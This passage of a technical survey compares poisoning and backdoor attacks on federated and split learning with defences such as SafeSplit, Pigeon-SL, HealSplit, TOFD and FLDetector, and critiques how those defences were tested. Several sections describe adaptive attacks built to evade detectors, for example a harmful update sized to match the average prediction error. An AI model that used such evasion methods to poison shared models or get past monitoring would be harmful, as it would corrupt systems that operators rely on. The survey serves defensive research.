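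The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the attacks either redirected the program to a malicious training routine or overwrote its results, which the recorder is designed to detect. A client that relabels its pictures before training can run the approved program correctly and send a poisoned update with a valid signature. Zhang and colleagues also describe Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but it can only show that the program used the data it loaded, not that the labels were right. They leave physical attacks, such as showing a camera false scenes, largely outside its scope.

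Ariffin, Zaki and colleagues (2025) combine attestation with other evidence in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*. Their system, SHeRAA-FL, gives each client a trust score and collects information including a fingerprint of the client's dataset, its running programs and its model's test performance. It also filters updates when combining them. Under label flipping, accuracy fell by 5.33%, compared with 99.6% for other approaches. A fingerprint can reveal that a client changed its data after enrolling, but not that the data was already poisoned, so performance tests and filtering still matter.

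Attestation could also make fake clients more expensive. If the server accepts only signatures from real hardware, an attacker needs a physical device for each fake client. But Sentinel can't simply be added to secure aggregation, because the server needs each individual update to check its signature.

### What would make a substitute trustworthy

An operator can reasonably call a client trusted if it knows who controls the client, someone has independently checked the data and labels, and the device can show that it ran the right program. Each kind of evidence can miss a problem that another might reveal. For example, an audited hospital may have good data but a compromised server, and a phone with a valid attestation may hold relabelled photographs. The server in FedSurrogate has none of this evidence about its donor clients and trusts them only because they resemble the other clients.

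The operator also needs to renew its trust in a client. Attestation can happen every round, but an auditor might visit once a year, and an attacker could take over the client the day after the visit. The client's data must suit the job too, which no check of the client's honesty can guarantee.

If the operator has a trusted spare client with useful data, it is often better to use it from the start. Suppose an operator has ten ordinary clients, two of them malicious, and two trusted spares with useful data. It ends up with the same ten honest clients whether it adds the spares after catching the attackers or includes all 12 clients from the start and then drops the attackers. But including the spares from the start gives it more honest data in the meantime and reduces the attackers' share of clients from 20% to 17%, and it keeps both benefits if it never catches the attackers.

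An operator keeps a client in reserve for a reason, and that reason can make the client a worse substitute. For example, a phone company could trust its employees' phones but may leave them out of training because employees don't write like its customers. A hospital that hasn't joined because its lawyers object won't be available in an emergency.

A better reason is that the trusted client is more useful for judging other clients than for replacing one attacker, because it can help the operator assess every client in every round. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* suggests that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server and provide the reference data. If the client also trained on that data, its assessments would be less independent, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without being good in general.

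Saving battery and bandwidth can also be a good reason to leave some clients idle. A company with several sensors of the same type at each site might run only one per round, since the others would record nearly the same data. If it finds that someone has tampered with the active sensor, it can inspect a neighbouring one and switch to it.

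## Detection and replacement in split learning

In sequential split learning, the operator has to detect the attack without simultaneous updates to compare, and a trusted substitute needs a clean version of the model to start from.

### What the server can compare

Comparing raw updates, as most federated detectors do, can mislead the server when clients train in turn. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each honest client moves it halfway towards the value that best fits its own data. Two honest clients have the same data, which 8 fits best. The first moves the weight from 0 to 4, an update of +4. An attacker then moves it to −8, and the second honest client moves it back to 0, an update of +8. The second honest update is twice as large as the first, even though the data is the same, because that client trained after the attacker.

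If the attacker is the third of ten clients to train and the server checks only at the end of the round, the server has to discard the work of the seven honest clients that followed. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, in *SafeSplit* (2025), point out that repeating the round may not help, since a client that behaved well the first time could attack the second time. Shabbir and colleagues warn that colluding clients can exploit the training sequence, and that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the training.

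The server always sees how its own layers change, but in the U-shaped version the clients keep the labels and compute the loss themselves.

Split federated learning makes clients easier to compare because they all start each round from the same weights. The main server can also judge single examples instead of whole clients, so an honest client with unusual data might lose a few examples without being excluded. The fed server can compare client-side weights, but these may be a tiny part of the model.

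### Does splitting the model limit an attacker?

In an early study, *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) found that splitting the model limits the damage malicious clients can do. They reasoned that a client with fewer weights has less room to hide a harmful change. They tested 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, and drew 100 clients per round from a larger pool for FEMNIST. The attackers knew the honest clients' updates. They took the average honest update, shifted each number by some multiple of the standard deviation, and chose the multiple that did the most damage after the server applied a robust aggregation rule.

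The table gives the accuracy lost to the attack, in percentage points, first with the trimmed mean and then with the median. A later cut leaves more layers with the client.

| Data and network | Federated learning | Split, early cut | Split, middle cut | Split, late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 47 / 39.5 | 14.7 / 6.8 | 40.9 / 36.9 | 46 / 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 49.3 / 29.2 | 9.1 / 7.4 | 29.4 / 26.3 | 41.4 / 29.1 |
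| FEMNIST, small network | 18 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 8 / 5.2 |

Khan and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold reduction in damage. That fits the early cuts on CIFAR-10, where the loss was three to six times smaller, but most of the benefit disappeared with a late cut. They also attacked only the client-side weights and left attacks on the smashed data for later work.

Later researchers say that splitting the model creates new ways to attack it. *HealSplit* lists inputs, labels, smashed data and client-side weights as separate targets. In its tests of split federated learning with plain averaging, two malicious clients out of ten altered their input images and cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 96.9% to 10.1%, no better than guessing. Poisoning the smashed data alone had no effect on average accuracy. Rieger and colleagues argue that the U-shaped split gives attackers more power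 by letting them change the loss as they like.

The number of weights a client holds seems to be a poor measure of the harm it can do. In Rieger and colleagues' main network, the clients hold only 14,666 of about 11.2 million weights (0.13%), but without a defence, a backdoor triggered by a coloured rectangle worked every time. A client changes the server's layers through the data and gradients it sends, so the operator can't secure the model by checking the client-side weights alone. Khan and colleagues' result is better read as a finding about one route of attack.

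Cutting the network early also reduces privacy. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) note in *SplitOut* that the outputs of earlier layers are closer to the original inputs and so reveal more about them. Clients may also need to detect a malicious server, which can steer the training of their layers through the gradients it returns. Erdoğan and colleagues have each client check those gradients for outliers.

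### SafeSplit: returning to an earlier model

SafeSplit checks the model after each client trains, before the next one starts. Rieger and colleagues designed it for U-shaped split learning, where the server holds only the middle layers, called the backbone. The server needs no data of its own. They assume that the server is honest, that fewer than half the clients are malicious, and that the attackers want to plant a backdoor and know how the defence works.

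With $N$ clients, the server keeps the last $N$ versions of the backbone, $B_i$, and gives each of them two scores.

The first score measures how unusual the latest change was. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a set of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and keeps only the slow ones:

$$S_i = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_i - B_{i-1}), \qquad E_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert S_i - S_j \rVert$$

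Here $N_i$ contains the $N/2+1$ changes closest to $S_i$, much as in Krum. The method uses slow waves because networks tend to learn new behaviour in them first. An honest client mostly refines what the model has already learned, while an attacker has to train it to contradict this, for example by classifying some cars as birds.

The second score concerns direction. The server measures the angle between versions of the backbone,

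$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{\langle B_i, B_{i-1}\rangle}{\lVert B_i\rVert\,\lVert B_{i-1}\rVert}$$

and how quickly this angle changes from step to step. Changing the size of the weights without changing their direction doesn't affect the angle.

A version passes if it is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores. The server starts with the newest version and goes back until it finds one that passes. The next client trains from that version's backbone and the matching client-side layers. Clients sign the layers they pass on, so the next client can check where the layers came from without showing them to the server.

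SafeSplit therefore replaces the model's state but keeps the same clients. As in SafeFL, a skipped client can train again in the next round. An operator with a trusted spare client could let it train from the restored state in the attacker's place, though Rieger and colleagues don't test this.

Most of the tests had ten clients, two of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client drew 80% of its pictures from all classes and the rest from one main class. The results in the table are percentages. The first backdoor makes the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and the others use a small rectangle as the trigger.

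| Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Traffic signs | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

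SafeSplit also stopped the striped-background attack when up to 40% of clients were malicious, but the data was only moderately non-IID. In the hardest setting, each client drew 60% of its images from all classes, and the CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign tests used IID data.

The rule also inevitably rejects many honest versions. With ten clients, it accepts six versions on each score, so at least four fail even when nobody is attacking. If the order of honest scores were random, the newest version would fail each test 40% of the time. Rieger and colleagues say that a defence for split learning must be able to accept every model when there is no attack. In their test without attackers, accuracy after 50 rounds was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. The average loss is small, but a client whose data is always unusual could be skipped every time.

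Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit against attackers who knew the defence and trained on a combined loss, $\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$. The first term rewards learning the backdoor, and the second rewards looking normal on one or both of SafeSplit's scores. In some runs the attackers also knew the server's backbone, which they wouldn't normally see. The backdoor never worked against SafeSplit, but it worked 51–62% of the time without a defence for three values of $\alpha$. Another attack put the backdoor only in the client's final layers, which the server can't inspect, but this failed even without a defence.

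Attacks late in training may be harder to stop. Rieger and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of honest and malicious clients shrinks as accuracy levels off, and they recommend ending training at that point. A missed attack could also last, because later honest clients would build on the poisoned model and their changes would look normal.

SafeSplit did less well in an outside test by Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), reported in *SecureSplit*. They ran it with ten clients, two of them malicious, using Rieger and colleagues' backdoor attack. On four image datasets, the backdoor still worked 15–32% of the time, compared with 72–94% without a defence. They were testing SafeSplit as a rival to their own method and don't explain why their results differ from the near-zero rates in the table. Different networks or training settings could account for the difference, but an operator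 still shouldn't count on near-zero rates.

SafeSplit is close to attack-agnostic, since it does not require knowing how many attackers there are or exactly how they attack. But it relies on attackers making large changes that contradict earlier training, so Yue and colleagues' term "uninformed" describes it better.

### Pigeon-SL: one more group than there are attackers

If at most $f$ clients are malicious and the server divides the clients into $f+1$ groups, at least one group contains no attackers. *Pigeon-SL* uses this fact to defend basic split learning. For example, it divides 20 clients into five groups of four to withstand four attackers.

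1. At the start of each round, the server assigns the clients to groups at random. Every group starts from the same model.
2. Within each group, the clients train one after another as usual.
3. The last client in each group runs its layers on a shared reference dataset and sends the outputs to the server, which computes the group's loss.
4. The server keeps the model of the group with the lowest loss and discards the others. All groups start from that model in the next round.

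The last client in the winning group could send good outputs for the test and then pass on corrupted weights. To catch this, the first client in each new group also runs the weights it has received on the reference dataset. At least one of these $f+1$ clients is honest, so the server will see outputs that don't match the earlier ones. It then goes back and chooses another group. But a malicious first client could also report false outputs for good weights, and the description doesn't include a way for the server to identify which client lied.

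Pigeon-SL selects a model state without identifying or replacing any client. It is attack-aware because it needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. Slightly underestimating this number isn't always disastrous. With 20 clients in five random groups, a fifth attacker would leave no clean group in about 7% of rounds, while eight attackers would do so in about 53%.

A cautious limit requires more groups, so the server discards more work. With five groups, it keeps only a fifth of each round's training. The variant Pigeon-SL+ compensates by letting the winning group train four more times, for a total of 36 client turns per round instead of 20. As the paper describes it, the server compares the groups' losses only before these extra turns. An attacker in the winning group could therefore behave well until the selection and poison the model afterwards. Every group would start the next round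 from that poisoned model, so the server could no longer find a clean alternative by comparing them.

The experiments used 12 clients for handwritten digits and 20 for CIFAR-10. Malicious clients shifted every label by three classes, replaced most of the smashed data with noise, or reversed the gradients they received before updating their own layers. The results appear only as curves. On CIFAR-10, ordinary split learning learned nothing when malicious clients sent noisy smashed data, while both versions of Pigeon-SL trained successfully with four attackers. Accuracy and speed fell as the number of attackers rose to nine.

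None of these attackers tried to exploit the selection rule, and none planted a backdoor, which a test on clean examples could miss. The attackers have the reference dataset, because the server sends it to every client before training, so they could make sure their model does well on those examples.

The reference data was also generous, with 3,000 examples from the same distribution as the clients' data, more than the 2,500 that each CIFAR-10 client held. With non-IID data, a group that includes the only children's hospital might do worse on typical examples and so lose to another group. The other hospitals in its group would then lose their work too.

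### HealSplit: replacing the smashed data

HealSplit is the closest method to Abacha and colleagues' detect-and-replace approach, but it works on individual examples. It is designed for split federated learning, where malicious clients may alter inputs, labels, smashed data or client-side weights, or combine these attacks.

The server first connects each piece of smashed data to its most similar neighbours, forming a network of examples. Poisoned examples tend to resemble one another and have few links to clean ones. The server scores each example with a version of PageRank, the method once used to rank web pages by their links, and flags those whose score $r$ is below a threshold:

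$$T = \min\Big(\arg\min_r \hat{f}(r),\; Q_\rho\Big)$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is a smooth estimate of the score distribution, so its lowest point may mark the gap between two groups. $Q_\rho$ is the score below which a fixed percentage $\rho$ of examples fall.

Next, the server trains a generative adversarial network on the examples that passed. Its generator produces artificial smashed data, and its discriminator learns to distinguish that from real smashed data. A separate checking network learns from two models, one of clean data and one of the attack's patterns. It accepts an artificial example only if it assigns the example to the right class with high confidence. Accepted examples replace the flagged ones, and training continues.

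*HealSplit* calls the method attack-agnostic because it needs no prior knowledge of the attack type, but the threshold weakens that claim. The server can never flag more than $\rho$ per cent of examples, so if attackers poison a larger share, some poisoned examples get through. Choosing $\rho$ therefore requires guessing the largest share that attackers will poison. The method also relies on poisoned examples forming isolated clusters, which a varied attack might avoid.

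The main experiment split handwritten digits IID among ten clients, two of them malicious. HealSplit's accuracy was at least 92.4% under all seven attacks, compared with 97.2% without an attack. When attackers altered both inputs and smashed data, HealSplit reached 93.9%, and the best of ten other methods reached 76.3%. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, HealSplit reached only 53.9%. It reached 96.0% when attackers poisoned client-side weights. It's unclear why it did so well there, since those weights reach every client after averaging and should distort honest clients' smashed data too.

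The experiments don't show how much the artificial data contributes. Removing the training method for the checking network cut accuracy from 93.9% to 74.4%, but no test covered dropping the flagged examples without replacing them. If the server wrongly flags an honest client's rare examples, the generator will probably replace them with more typical ones, much as FedSurrogate's donors do.

An attacker that knows the defence can train its poisoned examples to score like clean ones. They then pass the filter and enter the data that trains the generator. *HealSplit* reports a noticeable drop in accuracy under this attack, though the method still did better than the strongest alternative. The paper shows the results only in a chart, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

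### TOFD: keeping a suspect's good examples

*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), which shares two authors with HealSplit, tested HealSplit again alongside a new method. The new tests used 100 clients instead of ten and 300 training epochs instead of 100, with 20% of clients malicious as before. The table gives percentage accuracy on IID handwritten digits.

| What the attackers altered | HealSplit, original test | HealSplit, new test | Median, new test | TOFD, new test |
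|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 96.9 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Client-side weights | 96.0 | 91.9 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
| Smashed data | 96.8 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 95.4 |
| Labels | 96.7 | 67.2 | 83.0 | 92.7 |
| Inputs and smashed data | 93.9 | 80.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Weights and smashed data | 92.4 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 93.4 |
| Labels and smashed data | 93.9 | 49.5 | 76.3 | 83.7 |

Under label attacks, HealSplit's accuracy was far below its original result and below the median's, which needs no generator or checking network. With non-IID data, it fell further, to 54.6% when attackers altered only labels and 36.1% when they also altered smashed data. The original paper reported that accuracy stays high as the number of clients grows. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it makes the original results look much less general.

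TOFD judges clients separately for each class. The server compares the smashed data that a client sends for, say, pictures of the digit 3 with a running record of what such data has looked like. It sets aside clients that are unusually far from this record, then gives them a second chance. Let $C_k$ be the trusted clients for class $k$, and let $\Delta$ measure how much two groups' data differ. The server calculates

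$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \max_{c \in C_k} \Delta\big(C_k,\; C_k \setminus \{c\}\big)$$

which is the largest shift that removing any one trusted client would cause. It takes a suspect back if adding the suspect causes no larger shift. This is much like FedSurrogate's rescue step, except that the variety among trusted clients sets the limit.

For the remaining suspects, the server drops only the examples that are too far from the normal range for their class. Finally, the server trains a second model on the discarded examples and penalises agreement between its own layers and that model, to weaken any influence that got past the filter.

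TOFD removes data without replacing it. Like SafeSplit, it doesn't require knowing the number of attackers, but it relies on most clients being honest. With non-IID data, most of the clients that have each class must also be honest. TOFD also needs the labels, so the server couldn't use it in this form with U-shaped learning.

Xie and colleagues also tested a version that discards whole clients instead of single examples, one of the few direct tests of how much a suspected client's remaining data contributes. When attackers altered both inputs and smashed data, discarding whole clients lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 11.3 percentage points across two datasets, with larger losses on non-IID data.

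That seems too much to attribute to losing the attackers' data. In the 2019 experiment with adaptive model averaging, losing three of ten clients lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points. TOFD's filter may also be flagging many honest clients, in which case keeping their good examples would matter a lot. The paper reports how many poisoned examples the filter catches but not how many honest clients it flags.

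Attackers who know the defence can keep the shift they cause just below $\mathrm{MP}_k$, as an honest client with unusual data might. Xie and colleagues tested this attack on five datasets, again reporting the results only in a chart. Some of the poison passed the filter and its effects built up over time, but TOFD remained more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

### SecureSplit: when clients hold different features

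SecureSplit deals with a different arrangement, in which clients hold different information about the same people. One institution might have customers' incomes and another their repayment records. The clients train in parallel. The server holds the labels and joins the clients' smashed data for each customer.

Dou and colleagues filter these joined examples. The server compresses each one to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar examples close together, and then expands the result again in a way that exaggerates differences. It finds the median of all the examples and the smallest radius $R$ around it that includes at least half of them. Because that would exclude too many clean examples, it enlarges the radius to

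$$R_{\text{adp}} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\Big)R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the examples and $\alpha$ is set to 1.5. The server drops everything outside the larger radius. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious or what trigger they use, but it assumes that most examples are clean. Attackers poisoned 1% of examples in the main tests and up to 10% in others.

With four clients, one of them malicious, SecureSplit kept the success rates of four existing backdoor attacks at or below 9% on four image datasets. Accuracy was about the same as without a defence or slightly higher. But wrongly dropping clean examples does lower accuracy, which fell by 3–6 points on CIFAR-10 with the smaller radius $R$.

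Dou and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker that had full knowledge of it and searched for the strongest trigger that would keep its examples inside the radius. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 8% of the time, compared with 79% without a defence. With three malicious clients out of eight, it worked 14% of the time, compared with 97%. This test is more informative than a chart of average accuracy, though the attacker adjusted only the trigger's strength and not its form.

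The operator can't tell from a flagged example which client altered it, because the server scores the joined data. Even if the operator found the attacker, there would rarely be another client to replace it. If only one client, such as a bank, has the customers' income data, dropping that client would remove the data from every example.

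## Whether test results carry over to deployed systems

Nearly all the results come from simulations in which researchers choose the clients, the data and the attackers. These choices can make a defence look better than it is, or an attack look more dangerous than it would be in a deployed system.

### Six weaknesses in published tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 defences and found six common weaknesses in how researchers had tested them.

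| Weakness | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% use IID data |
| Slow training | About 40% use FedSGD, in which clients take a single training step per round |
| Small set-ups | Only 24% test a large population of devices |
| Simple attacks | About 40% use attacks such as random noise or flipped labels |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results for individual clients |

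In the abstract, the MNIST figure refers to defences tested only on MNIST, but the paper's list of the 50 includes only about six such defences.

Khan and colleagues then retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% of clients malicious. Easy datasets hid the threat. Under the same attack, a model trained with federated averaging and the trimmed mean lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. Slow training exaggerated the threat because it gave attackers more time. On MNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% with FedSGD, which ran for 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% with federated averaging, which needed 50.

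Test results also depend on how researchers divide the data among clients. One common method, which Dou and colleagues used to test SafeFL, gives each group of clients extra examples of one class, so clients within a group have very similar data. Another method draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ more in both the classes and the number of examples they have. On pictures of clothing, with the most uneven version of each split, a model trained with the trimmed mean was 75% accurate under attack with the grouped split and 59% accurate with the Dirichlet split. A stronger attack reduced accuracy with the Dirichlet split to 51%. Without an attack, accuracy was similar for the two splits, at 84% and 86%.

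Detect-and-replace works especially well on grouped data because every honest client has several others that closely resemble it. An honest client is therefore less likely to look like an outlier, and the server can easily find it a suitable donor. A deployed system may include a client with no such group, such as the only children's hospital in a consortium.

### What happened to FLDetector and FedRecover

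FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and the clothing images without flagging any honest clients, but it missed every attacker on the more varied FEMNIST data. It classified 90% of FEMNIST clients correctly in Dou and colleagues' tests, which used a different attack, so a detector's error rate against one attack is a poor predictor of its error rate against another, even on the same data.

Khan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from its predictions. The attacker sends

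$$g_t^i = g_{t-1}^i + \hat{H}_t(w_t-w_{t-1}) + P, \qquad \lVert P\rVert = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{g}_t^k-g_t^k\rVert$$

The first two terms are the server's prediction. The third, $P$, is a harmful change exactly as large as the average client's prediction error, so the attacker looks about as predictable as the other clients. The table gives FLDetector's error rates, in per cent, with 20% of clients malicious.

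| Dataset | FedSGD: honest clients flagged | FedSGD: attackers missed | Federated averaging: honest clients flagged | Federated averaging: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Clothing pictures | 62 | 30 | 6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 33 | 17 | 67 |
| FEMNIST | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Replacing the flagged clients would have been a poor decision even where FLDetector caught most attackers. With FedSGD on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 13 of the 20 attackers but also about 28 of the 80 honest clients, so most of the clients replaced would have been honest. The FEMNIST result isn't evidence that the new attack evades detection, because FLDetector had already failed on that dataset against an ordinary attack.

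These attackers know more than most real ones would, because calculating the average error requires other clients' updates. But a client that takes part in every round receives the shared models and could probably approximate the prediction from them. It could then guess a safe size for $P$ from its own honest updates.

FedRecover also did worse on harder data. Even with a correct list of attackers, the repaired model was 11 percentage points less accurate than the original unattacked model on FEMNIST and 19 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and flagged 30% of honest clients, accuracy after repair was 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. Cao and colleagues had reported much better results in their own tests with faulty lists.

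Repairing the model may not save work either. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy using 40 rounds of exact updates from clients, while training a new model for 40 rounds reached about 80% with no stored history. An operator that can train quickly may therefore do better to remove the attackers and start again.

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the pictures in nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% it reached with balanced data. But its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because the one common class dominated it. Overall accuracy could also hide the harm from wrongly excluding a client with rare data.

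### How defences compare on common code

Researchers often compare a new defence with rival defences that they have implemented and tuned themselves, which can make the comparison unfair. A 2025 benchmark reduces this problem by running 15 attacks and 17 defences on common code. It covers MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data, and two training algorithms, giving 2,040 combinations. The simulations have 20 or 50 clients, and every client takes part in every round.

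The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as percentages. The accuracy columns show average accuracy under attacks that alter updates, and the last column shows the average success rate of attacks that alter data, most of which are backdoor attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy, one step per round, IID | Same, non-IID | Accuracy, several passes per round, IID | Same, non-IID | Success of data attacks |
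|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4 | 51.1 | 63.5 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| FLTrust | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 75.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 17.6 |
| Median | 71.4 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 17.9 |
| MultiKrum | 67.1 | 46.0 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 8.6 |

The ranking of defenses depends heavily on the attack. FLTrust, DnC, the median and FLAME did best overall against altered updates. The best defenses against altered data were FLAME, MultiKrum, Krum and Bulyan, which combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy against altered updates on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the data attacks succeeded against it on almost half of their triggered or targeted inputs.

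According to the benchmark, almost no defence remains robust on non-IID data. This fairly describes the results with one training step per round, where FLAME and DnC each lost about 23 points. But attacks caused only part of the loss, since average accuracy across the defences fell from 74.7% to 63.0% on non-IID data even without an attack. With several passes per round, DnC lost only about one point on CIFAR-10, although it still fell from 97.6% to 74.5% on MNIST.

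FLTrust was the least affected by non-IID data, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The benchmark is therefore probably better evidence that good reference data helps than that a server can recognise attackers without it. It also doesn't test replacing malicious clients, and it scores the finished models rather than the detectors, so a defence can score well while excluding many honest clients.

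### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the threat to large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The team, which included two Google employees, instead tested much smaller shares of malicious clients. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

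| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That description is reasonable for poisoned data, but losing nine or ten points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 is malicious is serious. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with existing robust aggregation rules, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

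These results suggest that wrongly excluding clients can greatly reduce accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients, limiting the size of updates left accuracy at 86.6%, the same as plain averaging. The median reduced it to 84.2%, Bulyan to 81.1% and Krum to 46.9%. Krum's reduction of about 40 points was many times larger than those caused by the attacks in the table. A detector that regularly excludes useful clients could also do more harm than a rare, weak attacker.

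This comparison covers only untargeted attacks, and an operator can't use accuracy alone to weigh the harm of a backdoor against the harm of wrongly excluding clients. Losing two points of accuracy might be acceptable to prevent a dangerous backdoor in a medical model, but not to protect a keyboard's suggestions.

Khan and colleagues found even less danger on a dataset of posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with over 300,000 users as clients and 50 drawn each round. Their attack did serious damage when 20% of clients, or more than 60,000 accounts, were malicious. It had no effect on plain averaging when few clients were malicious, though the paper gives the cut-off as 5% in one place and 2%, which is still more than 6,000 accounts, in another.

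Taking over that many phones would be difficult, but an attacker who can register fake clients cheaply doesn't need to. In a small consortium of five hospitals, a single compromised member makes 20% of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These protections make an attack less likely, but they don't reduce the harm from a successful one.

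More recent attacks have also weakened the argument that real attackers know too little to do much damage. In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) report an attack that defeated eight leading defences without any knowledge of the honest clients. They also designed defences against it, then adapted the attack to defeat those too. *XFED* (2026) describes malicious clients that do harm without coordinating with each other or knowing the server's defence. It rejects the view that plain averaging is enough. It recommends FLTrust if the operator can collect a small trusted dataset, and otherwise MultiKrum when fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. That 20% limit is still far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

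### Why taking part in every round matters

Many simulations include a fixed number of attackers in every round. If an attacker controls one of 100 clients and the server picks ten at random each round, the attacker will take part in about one round in ten. A simulation that includes the attacker in every round gives it about ten times as many opportunities and leaves no rounds in which honest clients can undo the damage without interference.

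Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have at least four among ten randomly drawn clients in 99% of rounds. (The exact number is 69 if the server can't draw the same client twice in a round.) To have four on average, the attacker would need only 40.

They also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance, since $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. But that is the chance that one particular client is drawn in all five given rounds, and a group of attackers can take turns. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one is drawn in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one is drawn in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

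Fixed participation can also make a defence look better than it is, because it can rule out the malicious majorities that random selection sometimes produces. Whether it favours the attacker or the defender therefore depends on how the number in each round compares with the number in the pool.

### Backdoors under more practical conditions

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks with 100 clients, of which 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% were malicious. Each round used ten clients drawn at random, and the server used plain averaging with no defence. Training ran for 2,000 rounds on each of two image datasets and 500 rounds on each of two text and two tabular datasets. They compared a practical setting, where clients had different data, computing power and connections, with an ideal one, where devices were equally fast and reliable and the data was IID (except for FEMNIST, which kept its natural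 split).

Instead of reporting only the final attack success rate, they averaged it over the last 10% of rounds and measured how much it varied:

$$\mathrm{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R} a_t, \qquad \mathrm{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(a_t-\mathrm{BSA})^2}$$

Here $R$ is the set of final rounds and $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$. If a backdoor works 90% of the time in half of these rounds and 10% in the others, BSA is 50% and BSV is 40 points. Measuring only the last round would give 90% if that round happened to be a good one for the attacker.

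Several attacks succeeded almost every time in the ideal setting but became less reliable in the practical one. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, three of the four attacks had low success rates at every share of malicious clients. The fourth, which uses unusual inputs as its trigger, remained effective at every share. On Purchase, one attack succeeded often at only one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and the text datasets.

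Backdoors remain a threat under these conditions, although the success of any one attack is harder to predict. Attacks sometimes became less successful as the share of malicious clients rose.

The experiment doesn't show how much random participation contributed. The stated difference between the two settings is in the clients' data, devices and connections, and it is unclear whether the number of attackers per round also differed. Even the practical setting is small. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, each client is drawn about 200 times, whereas a phone in a very large system may take part only once. The tests used no detector, so they can't show whether weaker attacks are easier or harder to catch.

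### What federated learning platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower listed any protection against poisoning. These were robust aggregation rules such as Krum and Bulyan, and none replaced clients. Four of the nine industry platforms offered secure aggregation, which would hide the individual updates that most detectors need.

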